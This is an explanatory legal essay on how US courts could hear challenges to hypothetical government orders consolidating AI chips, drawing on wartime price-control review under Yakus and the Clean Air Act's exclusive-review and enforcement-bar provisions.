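# Sending legal challenges to AI chip consolidation orders to a single court

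## What a chip consolidation order is and how an owner could fight it today

A chip consolidation order is a government order that requires an owner of AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI models, to move them to a monitored facility, surrender them or have them destroyed. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, and a few firms make nearly all of them, so people who want governments to halt AI development tend to target the chips first. No country is known to have passed a law that authorises such orders. The idea comes from proposals for international agreements. A government that signed one would have to enforce it against companies, universities and other private owners, and some of them would go to court.

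How long those lawsuits could hold up a consolidation depends on domestic rules about which court hears the case, how soon the owner must file, and whether a judge may suspend the order in the meantime. The US Congress has sometimes written special rules on these points for a single programme. An exclusive-review provision is a clause in a statute that names the only court that may hear challenges to a class of government actions, and usually sets a deadline for filing them.

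### What the order would demand

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that argues for stopping the race to superintelligence, published a full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of AI training runs. The coalition would also gather AI chips into declared facilities open to inspectors, so that each side can check on the other.

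The rule applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Chips count together if they sit in the same place, share fast network links or work jointly on a task. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building are therefore exempt, but adding a third brings all 24 chips under the rule. Nobody may break up a cluster to get below the threshold. The head of the coalition's technical body could change the threshold immediately for thirty days where delay poses a security risk. Scher and colleagues think that it may have to drop to eight H100s.

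Each government would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find, list and consolidate every covered cluster. It would also have to give 14 days' notice of any chip transfer and wait for the technical body's approval. An appendix lays out a slower, staged schedule.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Target | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | Usually stay in place, with monitoring added |
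| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | Under monitoring; they move if the site cannot be secured |
| Over 100 | Day 100 | Under monitoring; clusters below 1,000 move to secured facilities |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | Authorities track them down and bring them in |

The 120 days apply to every covered cluster, but the appendix allows two years for the smallest. A national statute would have to pick one timetable, and the choice affects who sues and when. On the staged schedule, the first orders go to a few very large companies, whose chips mostly stay where they are. Smaller owners, who are far more numerous and widely spread, have their chips physically removed some months later.

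Chips could be consolidated without being confiscated. Owners could keep title and use their chips remotely for permitted work, much as cloud customers do now, or governments could buy the chips outright. The draft also does not call for destroying the existing stock, an option that Scher and colleagues considered and set aside because they believe inspectors can track and check the chips. But broken or surplus chips count as working ones until officials certify their destruction. A country that withdraws has twelve months to send its clusters abroad into approved hands or disable them permanently, so an owner could lose its chips because its government withdrew. The coalition's council could also demand that a country in breach give up hardware. Chips whose use inspectors cannot verify must be switched off, which might cost a company that rents out computing time nearly as much as losing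 them.

### What the proposals leave to national law

The draft agreement contains no clause on review by domestic courts. Its article on disputes applies only between governments, so a private owner has no part in the process. When one state raises a concern, the other must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the council takes over. For the United States, the commentary suggests eminent domain, the power to take private property for public purposes with compensation. It also cites the 1998 statute that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law as a precedent for binding private industry to a treaty.

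Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 are related to chip consolidation. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous AI systems, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). It covers running systems rather than possession of chips. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further. Companies that break its ban could have to surrender their technology to the government for destruction, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Scripps News), and could forfeit assets tied to violations, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026). A consolidation order would also apply to owners who had broken no law, and no published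 treaty draft appears to work out how a court would hear their objections.

### The suit an owner could bring now

Suppose Congress passed a statute that let the Commerce Department issue chip consolidation orders but did not mention courts. An owner would then sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which lets people harmed by a federal agency's final action challenge it in court. The owner would file a complaint in a federal district court, where federal cases normally begin, and ask the judge to set the order aside. The owner could argue that the department exceeded its authority under the statute, skipped a required procedure, violated the Constitution, or acted arbitrarily, which in practice means that the evidence the department had does not support its reasons. For instance, an owner might argue that chips in two buildings are not one cluster.

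*Governing AI R&D* (2025), a paper on litigation risk for American AI rules, sorts the likely challenges into First Amendment free-speech claims, administrative-law claims and Fourteenth Amendment claims. But the Fourteenth Amendment binds the states, so an owner fighting a federal order to hand over hardware would base its property and due-process arguments on the Fifth.

All 94 federal district courts would have jurisdiction, the legal power to decide the case. Venue rules, which determine which of those courts should hear it, narrow the choice only a little. An owner may generally sue where it is based, where the responsible officials sit, or where the chips are. A company based in California with servers in Texas has at least three choices, and in some parts of the country one judge hears nearly all the civil cases filed at a courthouse. Other owners would choose other districts. The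 government could win in one district and lose in another, and the appeals would go to different courts of appeals.

The general deadline for suing the United States is six years, longer than most AI chips stay in use. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the six years start only when a rule injures the particular plaintiff. Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, had joined a suit in 2021 against a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit-card fees, and the lower courts had counted the six years from the rule's publication. The decision changes little for an order addressed to a named owner, because the order injures the owner when it is issued. It matters for the general regulations behind the orders, such as the definition of a covered cluster. A firm that first came under that definition by buying its seventeenth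 H100 eight years after the programme began could still challenge it.

Filing a suit suspends nothing. The owner would have to move or give up its chips on schedule unless it won interim relief, meaning a preliminary injunction or stay that suspends the order until the court rules on its legality. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show four things:

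- it is likely to win in the end;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
- the balance of hardships tips its way;
- an injunction would serve the public interest.

When the government is the defendant, judges treat the last two factors as one. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court overturned limits that lower courts had put on the Navy's sonar training, because those courts had given too little weight to military readiness. Government lawyers defending a treaty meant to prevent human extinction would cite that decision.

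Whether a judge paused the order would then depend largely on what it did to the chips. An owner that kept title and remote access would lose money and convenience, and judges do not usually consider harm irreparable if a later payment can compensate for it. Destroying the chips is more likely to count as irreparable harm, and a shutdown that ends a small company's business may be too. A judge who doubted the order's legality would probably be most willing to pause it in those cases.

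Either side can immediately appeal a ruling on a preliminary injunction, but most other rulings can't be appealed until final judgment. A panel of three judges hears the appeal. The losing side may ask for rehearing en banc (a second hearing by the full court of appeals) and then petition the Supreme Court for certiorari (discretionary review). Ordinarily, the government has 60 days to answer a complaint, either side has 60 days to appeal when the United States is a party, and a petition for certiorari is due within 90 days. Those periods total 210 days, not counting the time for merits briefs and rulings, while the draft agreement allows 120 days for the entire consolidation.

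Courts can move much faster when they want to. President Truman seized the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952 without authority from any statute. A district judge ruled against him on 29 April. The Supreme Court took the case before the court of appeals had decided it, and ruled for the owners on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. The speed of the ordinary route therefore depends on the judges and the parties.

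Until 2025, one district judge could also halt a federal programme for everybody. *Trump v. CASA* (2025) mostly ended that. Three judges had blocked an executive order on birthright citizenship throughout the country, and the Supreme Court held, six to three, that such universal injunctions likely exceed the power Congress has given the federal courts. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief but should go no further. If one cloud company won an injunction against consolidation, the government could still collect chips from its competitors.

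This helps the government less than it seems to. Owners can still bring a class action, and within two weeks of *CASA* a judge in New Hampshire had blocked the citizenship order again for a provisional nationwide class. The Court also left open whether a judge may vacate a regulation under the APA, which would void it for all owners. And owners who can no longer rely on an injunction won by someone else have a reason to file their own suits, each in the district it prefers.

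### What export law already takes away

Congress has already limited court review of export controls on AI chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President control exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the licensing. The Act withdraws APA review of the bureau's actions, as Dong (2026) explains in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*. A plaintiff can still bring an ultra vires claim, which argues that an official acted wholly outside the powers the statute gives, but must point to a clear and mandatory prohibition that the official broke. A plaintiff can also bring a constitutional claim, relying on *Webster v. Doe* (1988), where the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee argue that his dismissal violated the Constitution even though the Court barred his APA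 claim.

Dong argues that the administration's demand for a share of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to China, at first 15 per cent and later 25, breaks the Act's flat ban on fees for licence applications. Plaintiffs in two earlier challenges to the bureau's authority had no such specific ban to cite. Dong works for a legal advocacy group and is urging companies to sue, which is a reason to discount her confidence somewhat. A Congressional Research Service analysis, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), found no court decisions on the fee ban and called it uncertain who would have standing, the legal right to bring the case. It also noted that chip sellers might not want to win, since the government could respond by refusing the licences.

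An owner under a consolidation order would easily have standing to sue, because the order is addressed to it. But if Congress copied the export exemption, the owner would lose the common argument that officials reasoned badly. A department that miscounted the owner's chips might then be fairly safe from challenge, unless the mistake also broke an explicit command in the statute. The existing exemption probably would not cover such an order. The 2018 Act regulates "in-country transfers", but the term refers to a change of user or use inside a foreign country, so an order to move servers from one American state to another would need new authority.

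Removing APA review also doesn't send the remaining claims to a single court, because an owner can still bring an ultra vires or constitutional claim against the bureau in any district court where venue is proper.

### The five parts of an exclusive-review provision

To change that, Congress would have to write a clause, which can have up to five parts. The first part names the court. This is often a court of appeals, which hears a petition for review, a challenge to an agency's action filed directly there without going through a trial court. This removes the choice among districts and one layer of litigation. Congress did this in 2018 for certain technology-security orders, and that regime figured in Anthropic's 2026 litigation.

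The second part is the deadline, which is commonly weeks or months instead of six years. Drafters must say when the filing period starts. If it starts when a regulation is published, it can end before a firm like Corner Post exists. Drafters must also decide whether to allow equitable tolling, which lets a court excuse a late filing if the party was diligent and extraordinary circumstances kept it from filing on time.

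The third element is the list of claims that the clause covers. A clause covering "any challenge to an order" could still allow an owner to bring a collateral challenge in another court. A collateral challenge is a suit that attacks an agency's procedure, structure or authority instead of its decision in one case. An owner who wants a friendlier court will try to describe its complaint that way.

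The fourth part governs interim relief. A clause can leave the *Winter* test alone, tighten it, or forbid injunctions until final judgment, as Congress has done for a few programmes. For a consolidation with a 120-day limit, this rule may matter more than the choice of court, because a year-long injunction from a single court would delay the programme more than ten slow suits with no injunction.

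The fifth is the enforcement bar, a rule that a person who could have challenged an order earlier may not argue that it is invalid when prosecuted or sued for disobeying it. Without one, the APA generally lets a defendant contest an agency's action in the enforcement case, so an owner could keep its chips, wait for the government to enforce the order, and only then argue that it was unlawful.

Provisions of this kind often appear in statutes about permits and regulations, where a typical challenger is a neighbour who objects to a pipeline or a power plant. The neighbour's right to sue usually comes from a statute, so Congress has fairly broad freedom to shorten the deadline, and a neighbour who misses it loses a chance to stop somebody else's project. A chip owner, however, is defending its own property. The Fifth Amendment entitles it to due process, which normally means notice and some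 kind of hearing, and to just compensation if the government takes the chips. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, that this duty to pay covers movable goods as well as land. The enforcement bar also creates a risk for the owner that the neighbour doesn't face. An owner who misses a short deadline and then refuses to move its chips could be punished under an order that no court has examined.

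## 1942 to 1944: wartime price controls and the Emergency Court of Appeals

The Emergency Price Control Act of January 1942 had all five parts. Congress passed it less than two months after the United States entered the Second World War, expecting shortages to push prices out of control. The Act created the Office of Price Administration, whose head, the Price Administrator, could set maximum prices for most goods and maximum rents in towns crowded with war workers. Anyone who wilfully charged more could go to prison for a year.

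### One route to one court

In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court set out the steps open to a seller who thought a price ceiling unlawful:

1. Within 60 days of the regulation, the seller filed a protest with the Price Administrator, the official who had issued it, and attached written evidence. After that the seller could raise only grounds that had arisen since.
2. The Administrator had to respond within 30 days of the protest or 90 days of the regulation, whichever came later. He could grant the protest, deny it with reasons, set a hearing or invite more evidence.
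3. Within 30 days of a denial, the seller could file a complaint with the Emergency Court of Appeals, a new court whose judges the Chief Justice picked from the existing federal courts. It could set a regulation aside only if the seller showed that it was unlawful or "arbitrary or capricious", and it worked mostly from the protest file.
4. The losing side had 30 days to petition the Supreme Court for certiorari, and the justices had to move such cases up their docket.

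No judge could suspend a price ceiling while a challenge was pending. Even a seller who won in the Emergency Court had to wait 30 days for the judgment to take effect, or longer if the government went to the Supreme Court. No other court, federal or state, could consider whether a regulation was valid. A judge hearing a prosecution could still consider whether the Act itself was constitutional, but not whether the Administrator had followed it.

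A seller who used all the time allowed, and was denied outright on the Administrator's last day, would have reached the Emergency Court 120 days after the regulation came out. The draft chip agreement allows the same 120 days for the whole consolidation. The wartime process could also take longer, because the Administrator could meet his deadline by calling a hearing, and the 1942 text set no date for his final answer. But the delay did the government little harm, since the price ceiling applied throughout.

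Congress had watched utility companies use lawsuits to delay rate-setting, and it did not want price control to depend on suits in 85 district courts and 11 courts of appeals. If courts upheld a price ceiling in Boston but not in Chicago, the difference would feed inflation. The government's brief in *Yakus*, which the Lone Dissent archive hosts, also cited simpler enforcement and the need for expert review.

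### The meat dealers

The early test cases came from the meat trade. The Administrator capped wholesale and retail meat prices but left livestock prices alone, so dealers paid more and more for beef but could not raise their own prices to match. *Yakus and the Administrative State* (Conde and Greve 2019) describes small dealers who had to choose between breaking the law and going out of business.

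A group of New Jersey wholesalers, who had not filed a protest, asked a federal district court to stop the local US Attorney from prosecuting them. The district court dismissed the suit because the Act left it no power to hear the case, and in *Lockerty v. Phillips* (1943) the U.S. Supreme Court agreed. The Constitution lets Congress decide whether to have lower federal courts at all, so it may also decide which of them can issue injunctions against a programme. The wholesalers argued that the Act closed every court to constitutional claims. The justices answered that the Emergency Court could hear such claims, because an unconstitutional regulation is not in accordance with law.

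*Lockerty* left open whether Congress could forbid interim relief altogether and whether a seller on trial for exceeding a price ceiling could argue that the ceiling was invalid.

Albert Yakus, president of the Brighton Packing Company in Boston, raised both. The Administrator had issued a revised beef regulation on 10 December 1942, and a jury later found that the defendants had knowingly broken it within eight days. A grand jury indicted Yakus on 24 February 1943, about two weeks after the deadline for protests. At trial he offered to prove that even the most efficient wholesaler would lose money selling beef at the ceiling price. The judge excluded the evidence as irrelevant, and the jury convicted him. In August 1943 the court of appeals upheld the conviction of another Boston-area dealer, Benjamin Rottenberg, according to the government's *Memorandum for the United States* in that companion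 case. The Supreme Court affirmed both convictions 6–3 in March 1944, and Yakus went to jail.

### Why the majority upheld the convictions

Chief Justice Harlan Stone answered mainly that the dealers could have challenged the regulation through the protest procedure but never did. They could win only by showing in advance that the procedure could not give them a fair hearing, and the Court would not assume that the Administrator or the Emergency Court would treat them unfairly. The sixty-day limit was short, but the justices had accepted limits of ten, eighteen and twenty days in earlier cases, and the country was at war.

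Stone defended the ban on interim relief partly by pointing out that the Act forced nobody to sell. A dealer could stop selling beef, file a protest and wait, without risking prosecution. The Administrator could also suspend his own regulation for a dealer with a good case. Judges had always been free to refuse an injunction when delay would hurt the public in ways no bond could compensate for, and Stone thought Congress could make that choice for them in advance.

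He then listed cases in which governments had collected taxes, requisitioned goods for war or destroyed food that endangered public health before a court reviewed the action. He also cited *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which the Court let Virginia cut down privately owned cedar trees without paying the owners for them, to protect apple orchards from disease.

Stone saw nothing new in the enforcement bar. He reasoned that people can lose even constitutional rights by failing to raise them at the right time. A shipper prosecuted for ignoring a filed railway rate could not argue in his defense that the rate was unreasonable; he had to take that claim to the Interstate Commerce Commission first. But the Court declined to say what would happen if a regulation was unconstitutional on its face, or if the government convicted a seller who was still diligently pursuing a protest.

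### Rutledge's objection

Justice Wiley Rutledge accepted much of this, including the single court and the rule that kept ceilings in force until that court struck them down. But in a dissent that Justice Frank Murphy joined, he objected to giving a court the power to convict while forbidding it to examine the regulation that the defendant had broken. He argued that Congress may withhold a case from a court altogether, but that a court that does hear the case is bound directly by the Constitution.

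Rutledge tested the majority's rule with a hypothetical regulation that set a lower ceiling for merchants of one race or religion. If a missed deadline cut off every later argument, a court would have to convict those merchants for charging what their competitors charged. The majority had reserved judgment on regulations that were void on their face, which weakens the example. Rutledge replied that discrimination may show up only in how officials apply a rule, and that proving it takes evidence the trial judge could not admit.

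He also thought the arrangement split a criminal trial in two. The Emergency Court would decide whether the regulation was valid, mostly on paper and without a jury, and a different court would decide whether the defendant had broken it. He wrote that the government didn't need a split trial to control prices, because it could get injunctions against sellers and have them punished for contempt if they disobeyed.

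If each trial judge could rule on validity, the same price ceiling might be enforceable in one district and unenforceable in the next, which Congress had set out to prevent. Rutledge's approach would have accepted some inconsistency to allow defendants a full defence at trial.

Justice Owen Roberts dissented on a broader ground. He argued that Congress had given the Administrator such loose instructions that no judge could ever find a violation, which made review in the Emergency Court "a solemn farce".

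### Hearings after the fact

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court decided a rent control case, *Bowles v. Willingham* (1944). Mrs Willingham owned three apartments in Macon, Georgia. In June 1943 the local rent director told her that he planned to lower the maximum rents. She sent in objections and affidavits, but he replied that he would go ahead. Before he issued the order, she persuaded a Georgia judge to block it temporarily, and the Administrator sued in federal court to stop her.

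The Court ruled for the Administrator. A landlord had no right to a hearing before a rent order took effect, because she could get one afterwards, and holding hearings for thousands of landlords first might have defeated the programme. The rent limits were not a taking of property, since nobody had to offer an apartment for rent.

Rutledge agreed with that result. He thought that in a civil case about property, Congress could give an owner one chance to contest an order and then enforce it without further argument, provided that the chance was adequate and the order was not invalid on its face. An agency that relied on civil enforcement and met these conditions would therefore have satisfied even Rutledge, who wrote the main dissent on this point.

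### What Congress softened

Three months after *Yakus*, Congress amended the Act. The amended text, published on the federal government's govinfo site, dropped the 60-day limit, so a seller could protest at any time. A seller could ask for a board of review to consider the protest and hear oral argument. If the Administrator took too long, the Emergency Court could set him a deadline, and a protest he had not decided by then counted as denied.

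The largest change helped defendants like Yakus. Within 30 days of arraignment, or five days after judgment, a defendant could ask the trial court for permission to challenge the regulation in the Emergency Court. The trial court had to grant permission if the objection was made in good faith and the defendant had a substantial excuse for not protesting earlier. Criminal proceedings then stopped until the Emergency Court ruled. If the Emergency Court struck down the regulation, the trial court had to dismiss the prosecution or cancel the conviction.

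Congress kept the single court and the ban on suspending price ceilings. If the government had sued for an injunction, a court that paused the case also had to order the seller to obey the ceiling in the meantime. A chip statute could work the same way. An owner would not be punished while the court considered its challenge, but its chips would stay sealed or switched off.

### The court's record

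For his dissent, Roberts counted the Emergency Court decisions he could find. Of 31 cases, the court had dismissed 28 and sent three back to the Administrator, and two of those three were not decided on the merits. By his count, the court had not struck down any regulation outright. He blamed the loose standards, and the judges' deference supports that explanation. But the Administrator could also amend a bad regulation at the protest stage, which may have kept some of the strongest complaints out of court. The count stops in early 1944, and there seems to be no readily available tally for the court's whole existence.

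There is less evidence on speed. In the Emergency Court of Appeals' *Galban Lobo Co. v. Henderson* (1942), the company filed its protest on 2 March 1942 and had a ruling before the end of the year. The case-law site Hall Approved lists only four opinions from 1942, three of them from that dispute, so the case is a poor guide to how quickly the court ruled in busier years. Sellers who started in the wrong court lost time. The Illinois Packing Company sued in a district court in 1944, and the judge dismissed the case because only the Emergency Court could hear it. According to the opinion on vLex, a legal database, the company then had to start over with a protest that October.

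Congress meant the court to close in June 1943. Instead it renewed the Act several times and added cases under the housing and defence-production laws of 1948 to 1950, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. A 1947 law allowed protests to be dismissed because the seller had waited too long, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix* (2012). The court heard its last case in 1961 and closed in April 1962.

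When wage and price controls returned under President Nixon, Congress centralized only the appeals. The Federal Judicial Center's *Temporary Emergency Court of Appeals* describes a court, created in December 1971, that heard appeals from the district courts, so challengers could start in their local court. The controls expired in 1974, but Congress gave the court energy-price cases as well, and it lasted until 1992.

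### From beef to chips

Both *Yakus* and *Willingham* relied on the fact that the owner could comply by doing nothing. A dealer could keep his beef, and a landlord could leave her apartment empty, without breaking the law while waiting for a ruling. A chip consolidation order would require the owner to act, so an owner who waited would be in breach. Stone distinguished the meat dealers from public utilities, which must go on serving customers at the disputed rate. A chip owner looks more like a utility, and could argue that the *Yakus* majority never approved making someone choose between obeying a possibly unlawful order and risking prison.

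Price control was also easier to undo than chip consolidation would be. Once the Emergency Court struck down a ceiling, a dealer could charge more for his next side of beef, and a buyer who had paid more than a valid ceiling allowed could sue for up to three times the difference. Under the 1944 text, however, a ruling against a regulation cancelled penalties but otherwise had no effect on past sales. A dealer who had obeyed an unlawful ceiling therefore generally bore the loss, though he still had his business. An owner whose chips have gone to a monitored facility can get them back if a court rules in its favour, but not if the government has destroyed them. Money would be a poor substitute if the agreement kept the owner from running a replacement cluster at home.

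The government would respond with the examples Stone listed. If officials may destroy suspect food before any hearing, and cut down infected cedars to save apple trees, they can probably act against chips they consider dangerous without holding a hearing first. That argument is stronger for moving chips than for destroying them, because once officials have sealed a cluster, they have removed the danger and can wait for a judge to rule.

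It is harder to tell how much the decisions depended on the war. Stone referred to it repeatedly, and the *Willingham* opinion held that later review was all that due process required "under the war emergency". Yet several of Stone's examples, such as tax collection and railway rates, came from peacetime, and Roberts complained that he could not tell whether the majority was relying on the war. A government carrying out a treaty in peacetime would have to persuade judges that the risk from uncontrolled AI development justifies the same treatment as wartime inflation. Rutledge had warned that other statutes would copy the bar on challenging a regulation's validity as a defense at trial. Congress copied it in peacetime with the Clean Air Act of 1970, and some justices have since doubted whether it should have.

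## 1970 to 2025: the Clean Air Act's sixty days and its bar on later defences

The Clean Air Act of 1970 put the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in charge of national limits on air pollution. It also took a rule from wartime price control, the bar on challenging a regulation as a defence in enforcement proceedings, and made it part of a permanent peacetime programme. A company that wanted to contest a major EPA rule had 30 days to petition a court of appeals, half the time the meat dealers had to file a protest. Congress extended the period to 60 days in 1977, when it rewrote the review clause, section 307(b).

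### Three rules for choosing a court

Every petition under section 307(b) now goes straight to a court of appeals. Which one depends on what EPA did. The text in the U.S. Code's *Administrative proceedings and judicial review* (2015) divides the cases like this:

- Challenges to "nationally applicable" actions, such as an ozone limit for the whole country, go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal court of appeals in Washington.
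- Challenges to "locally or regionally applicable" actions, such as the approval of one state's clean-air plan, go to the court of appeals for that region.
- A challenge to a local action goes to the D.C. Circuit after all if the action is "based on a determination of nationwide scope or effect" and EPA publishes a finding to that effect.

So the clause removes the district courts but leaves twelve courts of appeals that might hear a case.

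The 60 days start when notice of the action appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices. A challenger whose grounds arise only after the sixtieth day gets 60 days from when they arise. Asking EPA to reconsider does not extend the deadline. For most major rules, courts will consider only objections raised with EPA during the public comment period. A company that first examines a rule after it is final may therefore be unable to raise its best argument in court.

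Under the Clean Air Act, an EPA action that someone could have challenged by petition "shall not be subject to judicial review in civil or criminal proceedings for enforcement". This bar makes no exception for a defendant who did not know about the rule.

### Years spent finding the right court

The 1970 clause listed certain decisions for the courts of appeals and left the rest to district courts. In 1977 Congress added "any other final action" to the list. EPA had decided that its limits for new steam generators applied to the boilers at a Louisiana plant owned by PPG Industries, a glass and chemicals company. PPG was unsure whether the new words covered this decision, so it filed in both a district court and the Fifth Circuit, the court of appeals for that part of the South. Its petition has a 1977 docket number in the Fifth Circuit's *Ppg Industries, Inc. v. Harrison* (1979).

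The Fifth Circuit dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction. The Supreme Court reversed in May 1980, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Harrison v. PPG Indus., Inc* (1980). Justice Potter Stewart wrote for the majority that "any other final action" should be read literally, and that Congress could change the law if district courts would be better at reviewing such actions. PPG had filed in two courts, and it took more than two years to settle that the Fifth Circuit was the right one. The Environmental Law Reporter's commentary *High Court Rules All Final EPA Action Under Clean Air Act Reviewable* (1980) described the choice of forum as "a matter of chronic dispute".

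*Harrison* settled the choice between trial and appeals courts, but parties kept arguing about which appeals court. In a 2015 D.C. Circuit case, a trucking company and a road builders' association had petitioned both that court and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast. They told the D.C. Circuit that the case belonged in the Ninth Circuit, which had put off its own decision until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

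Environmental groups had the opposite problem when they asked the D.C. Circuit to review two 2020 EPA rules that lifted pollution controls around Houston and Dallas. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan (2022) wrote that the court could not reach the merits because the rules were local and EPA had not published a finding of nationwide scope, which only the agency can make.

Two Supreme Court decisions of 18 June 2025 show how long such disputes can last. The first concerned the requirement that most refineries blend ethanol and other renewable fuels into what they sell. Small refineries can ask EPA for an exemption if compliance would cause them "disproportionate economic hardship". EPA denied 105 of these requests in two notices of April and June 2022 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). It reasoned each time that only hardship caused by the fuel programme itself would count, and that refineries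 could pass the programme's costs on to customers.

Refineries sued around the country. According to EPA (2025), five regional courts decided that such cases belonged in the D.C. Circuit. The Fifth Circuit kept its case and ruled for six refineries on the merits in 2023. The D.C. Circuit struck down most of the denials in July 2024. In *Environmental Protection Agency v. Calumet Shreveport Refining, L.L.C., et al* (2025), the Supreme Court threw out the Fifth Circuit's judgment by seven votes to two because that court should have transferred the case. Three years after the denials, the parties were still arguing about which court should have heard the six refineries' case, although the Fifth Circuit and the D.C. Circuit had both ruled against EPA on the merits.

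The companion case was about smog that drifts across state lines. Each state must have a plan to stop its pollution from polluting the air of states downwind. In February 2023 EPA rejected 21 states' plans in one rule and announced that only the D.C. Circuit could review it, but states and energy companies sued in their regional circuits. Four of the five circuits that ruled on where the cases belonged kept them, but in 2024 the Tenth Circuit transferred Oklahoma's and Utah's to the D.C. Circuit. The Supreme Court reversed that transfer without dissent in *Oklahoma et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency et al* (2025). By then, two years and four months after EPA's rule, Oklahoma and Utah still had no final ruling on their plans.

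### The test from *Calumet*

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote both opinions and applied the same two steps in each.

1. Judges identify the "action" by looking at the power Congress gave EPA, and they ignore how EPA packages its decisions. Congress told EPA to rule on each refinery's request and each state's plan, so each denial was a separate, local action. Otherwise, Thomas reasoned, EPA could bundle unrelated matters into one notice and choose its own court.
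2. If the action is local, judges ask whether a nationwide reason was "the primary explanation for and driver of" it. EPA must have published its finding, but judges decide for themselves whether the finding is correct. The case stays in the regional court if EPA also relied heavily on "intensely factual" considerations, or if its main reason is open to debate.

The refineries' case met the second condition because EPA had presumed, for its two nationwide reasons, that it would deny every request, and it looked at each refinery's situation only to confirm that nothing rebutted the presumption. The states' case did not, because EPA rejected Oklahoma's and Utah's plans for reasons particular to those states. EPA did apply one national test, whether a state contributed at least 1 per cent of the permitted ozone level in another state, but only to identify the plans that needed a closer look.

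Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, wanted a simpler test that asked only whether the part of the statute EPA was applying calls for a nationwide determination. The majority's test required lawyers in the refinery case to sort through more than 280 pages of agency reasoning to work out where to sue. Gorsuch thought the states' case could have come out the other way under the majority's test. Thomas answered that Congress had created any difficulty in the scheme and could fix it. The day after the decisions, Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court's Clean Air Ruling Risks Enforcement Divide* (2025) reported that legal observers saw potential for regional courts to split over clean-air standards.

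Gorsuch seems right about the problem, and a chip statute that copied the division would probably have it too. A consolidation order looks local because it applies to a particular cluster in a particular place. Disputes over it would often depend on facts about the site, such as how many chips are there and whether they share a network. Owners in Texas and Virginia would go to different courts of appeals, even if the department published all its orders in one notice. The department might get all the cases into the D.C. Circuit by basing its orders on a national presumption, as EPA did with the refineries, but owners could fight over that for years. If Congress wants one court for chip orders, it would do better to name the court without conditions.

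### What stays can still do

Section 307 bars courts from granting a stay or injunction before final judgment only in cases about noncompliance penalties, which EPA charges to cancel out what a polluter saves by breaking the rules. In other cases under the Act, judges keep their ordinary power to suspend a rule while they review it.

Courts have stayed major programmes under the Act. On 23 October 2015 EPA published the Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon emissions from existing power plants. States and energy companies petitioned the D.C. Circuit, which refused a stay in January 2016. On 9 February the Supreme Court granted one by five votes to four, without explaining why. Section 307(b) had put all the challenges to this national rule before one court, with a short deadline for filing, but the Supreme Court still stopped the plan 109 days after publication. It never took effect, and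 in 2022 the justices held that EPA had lacked authority for the plan's central method.

The division among courts contributed to another stay. After rejecting the states' smog plans, EPA imposed a federal plan on 23 states in June 2023. Regional courts had begun suspending the rejections, eventually for 12 states, including Oklahoma and Utah, and EPA could not enforce the federal plan in those states. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the plan for the others. In *Ohio v. EPA*, in June 2024, the Supreme Court suspended the plan for the parties that had asked, again by five to four. The majority found that EPA had probably acted arbitrarily because it had not explained why a plan for 23 states still made sense for a much smaller group, according to LexPlug's case summary, *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

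Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, partly because she doubted that anyone had raised the objection clearly enough during the comment period. Her argument did not save the plan, and neither did having a single national court hear the challenges to it. If one court had also heard all the challenges to the rejections, it might have suspended all of them or none, and would have been less likely to leave EPA with a programme that applied in only some of the intended states.

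Chip consolidation would be at least as vulnerable to a partial stay, because a stay covering one group of owners would leave a gap that inspectors from other countries would notice. The Clean Power Plan's 109 days is also close to the draft agreement's 120.

### Doubts about the enforcement bar

The Supreme Court first considered the bar in a case against a demolition contractor, the Adamo Wrecking Company. A 1973 EPA rule required crews to wet and remove asbestos before demolishing a building, and prosecutors charged Adamo with ignoring it at a site in Detroit. The company replied that the Act made it a crime to violate an "emission standard", and that this rule prescribed a way of working but set no limit on emissions. The government argued that the company should have raised this in 1973, within the 30 days.

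In *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (January 1978), the Supreme Court sided with the company by five votes to four. Justice William Rehnquist's narrow opinion held that the 1970 clause protected only the kinds of action it listed. A trial judge therefore had to check whether the rule really was an emission standard, but could not consider whether EPA had followed the right procedure or had enough evidence. The price-control bar in *Yakus* had left less room for this argument because it covered every regulation the Administrator issued. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has been closer to that model, because nearly every final EPA action now comes under section 307(b). A defendant today would probably gain little by arguing that a rule is the wrong type.

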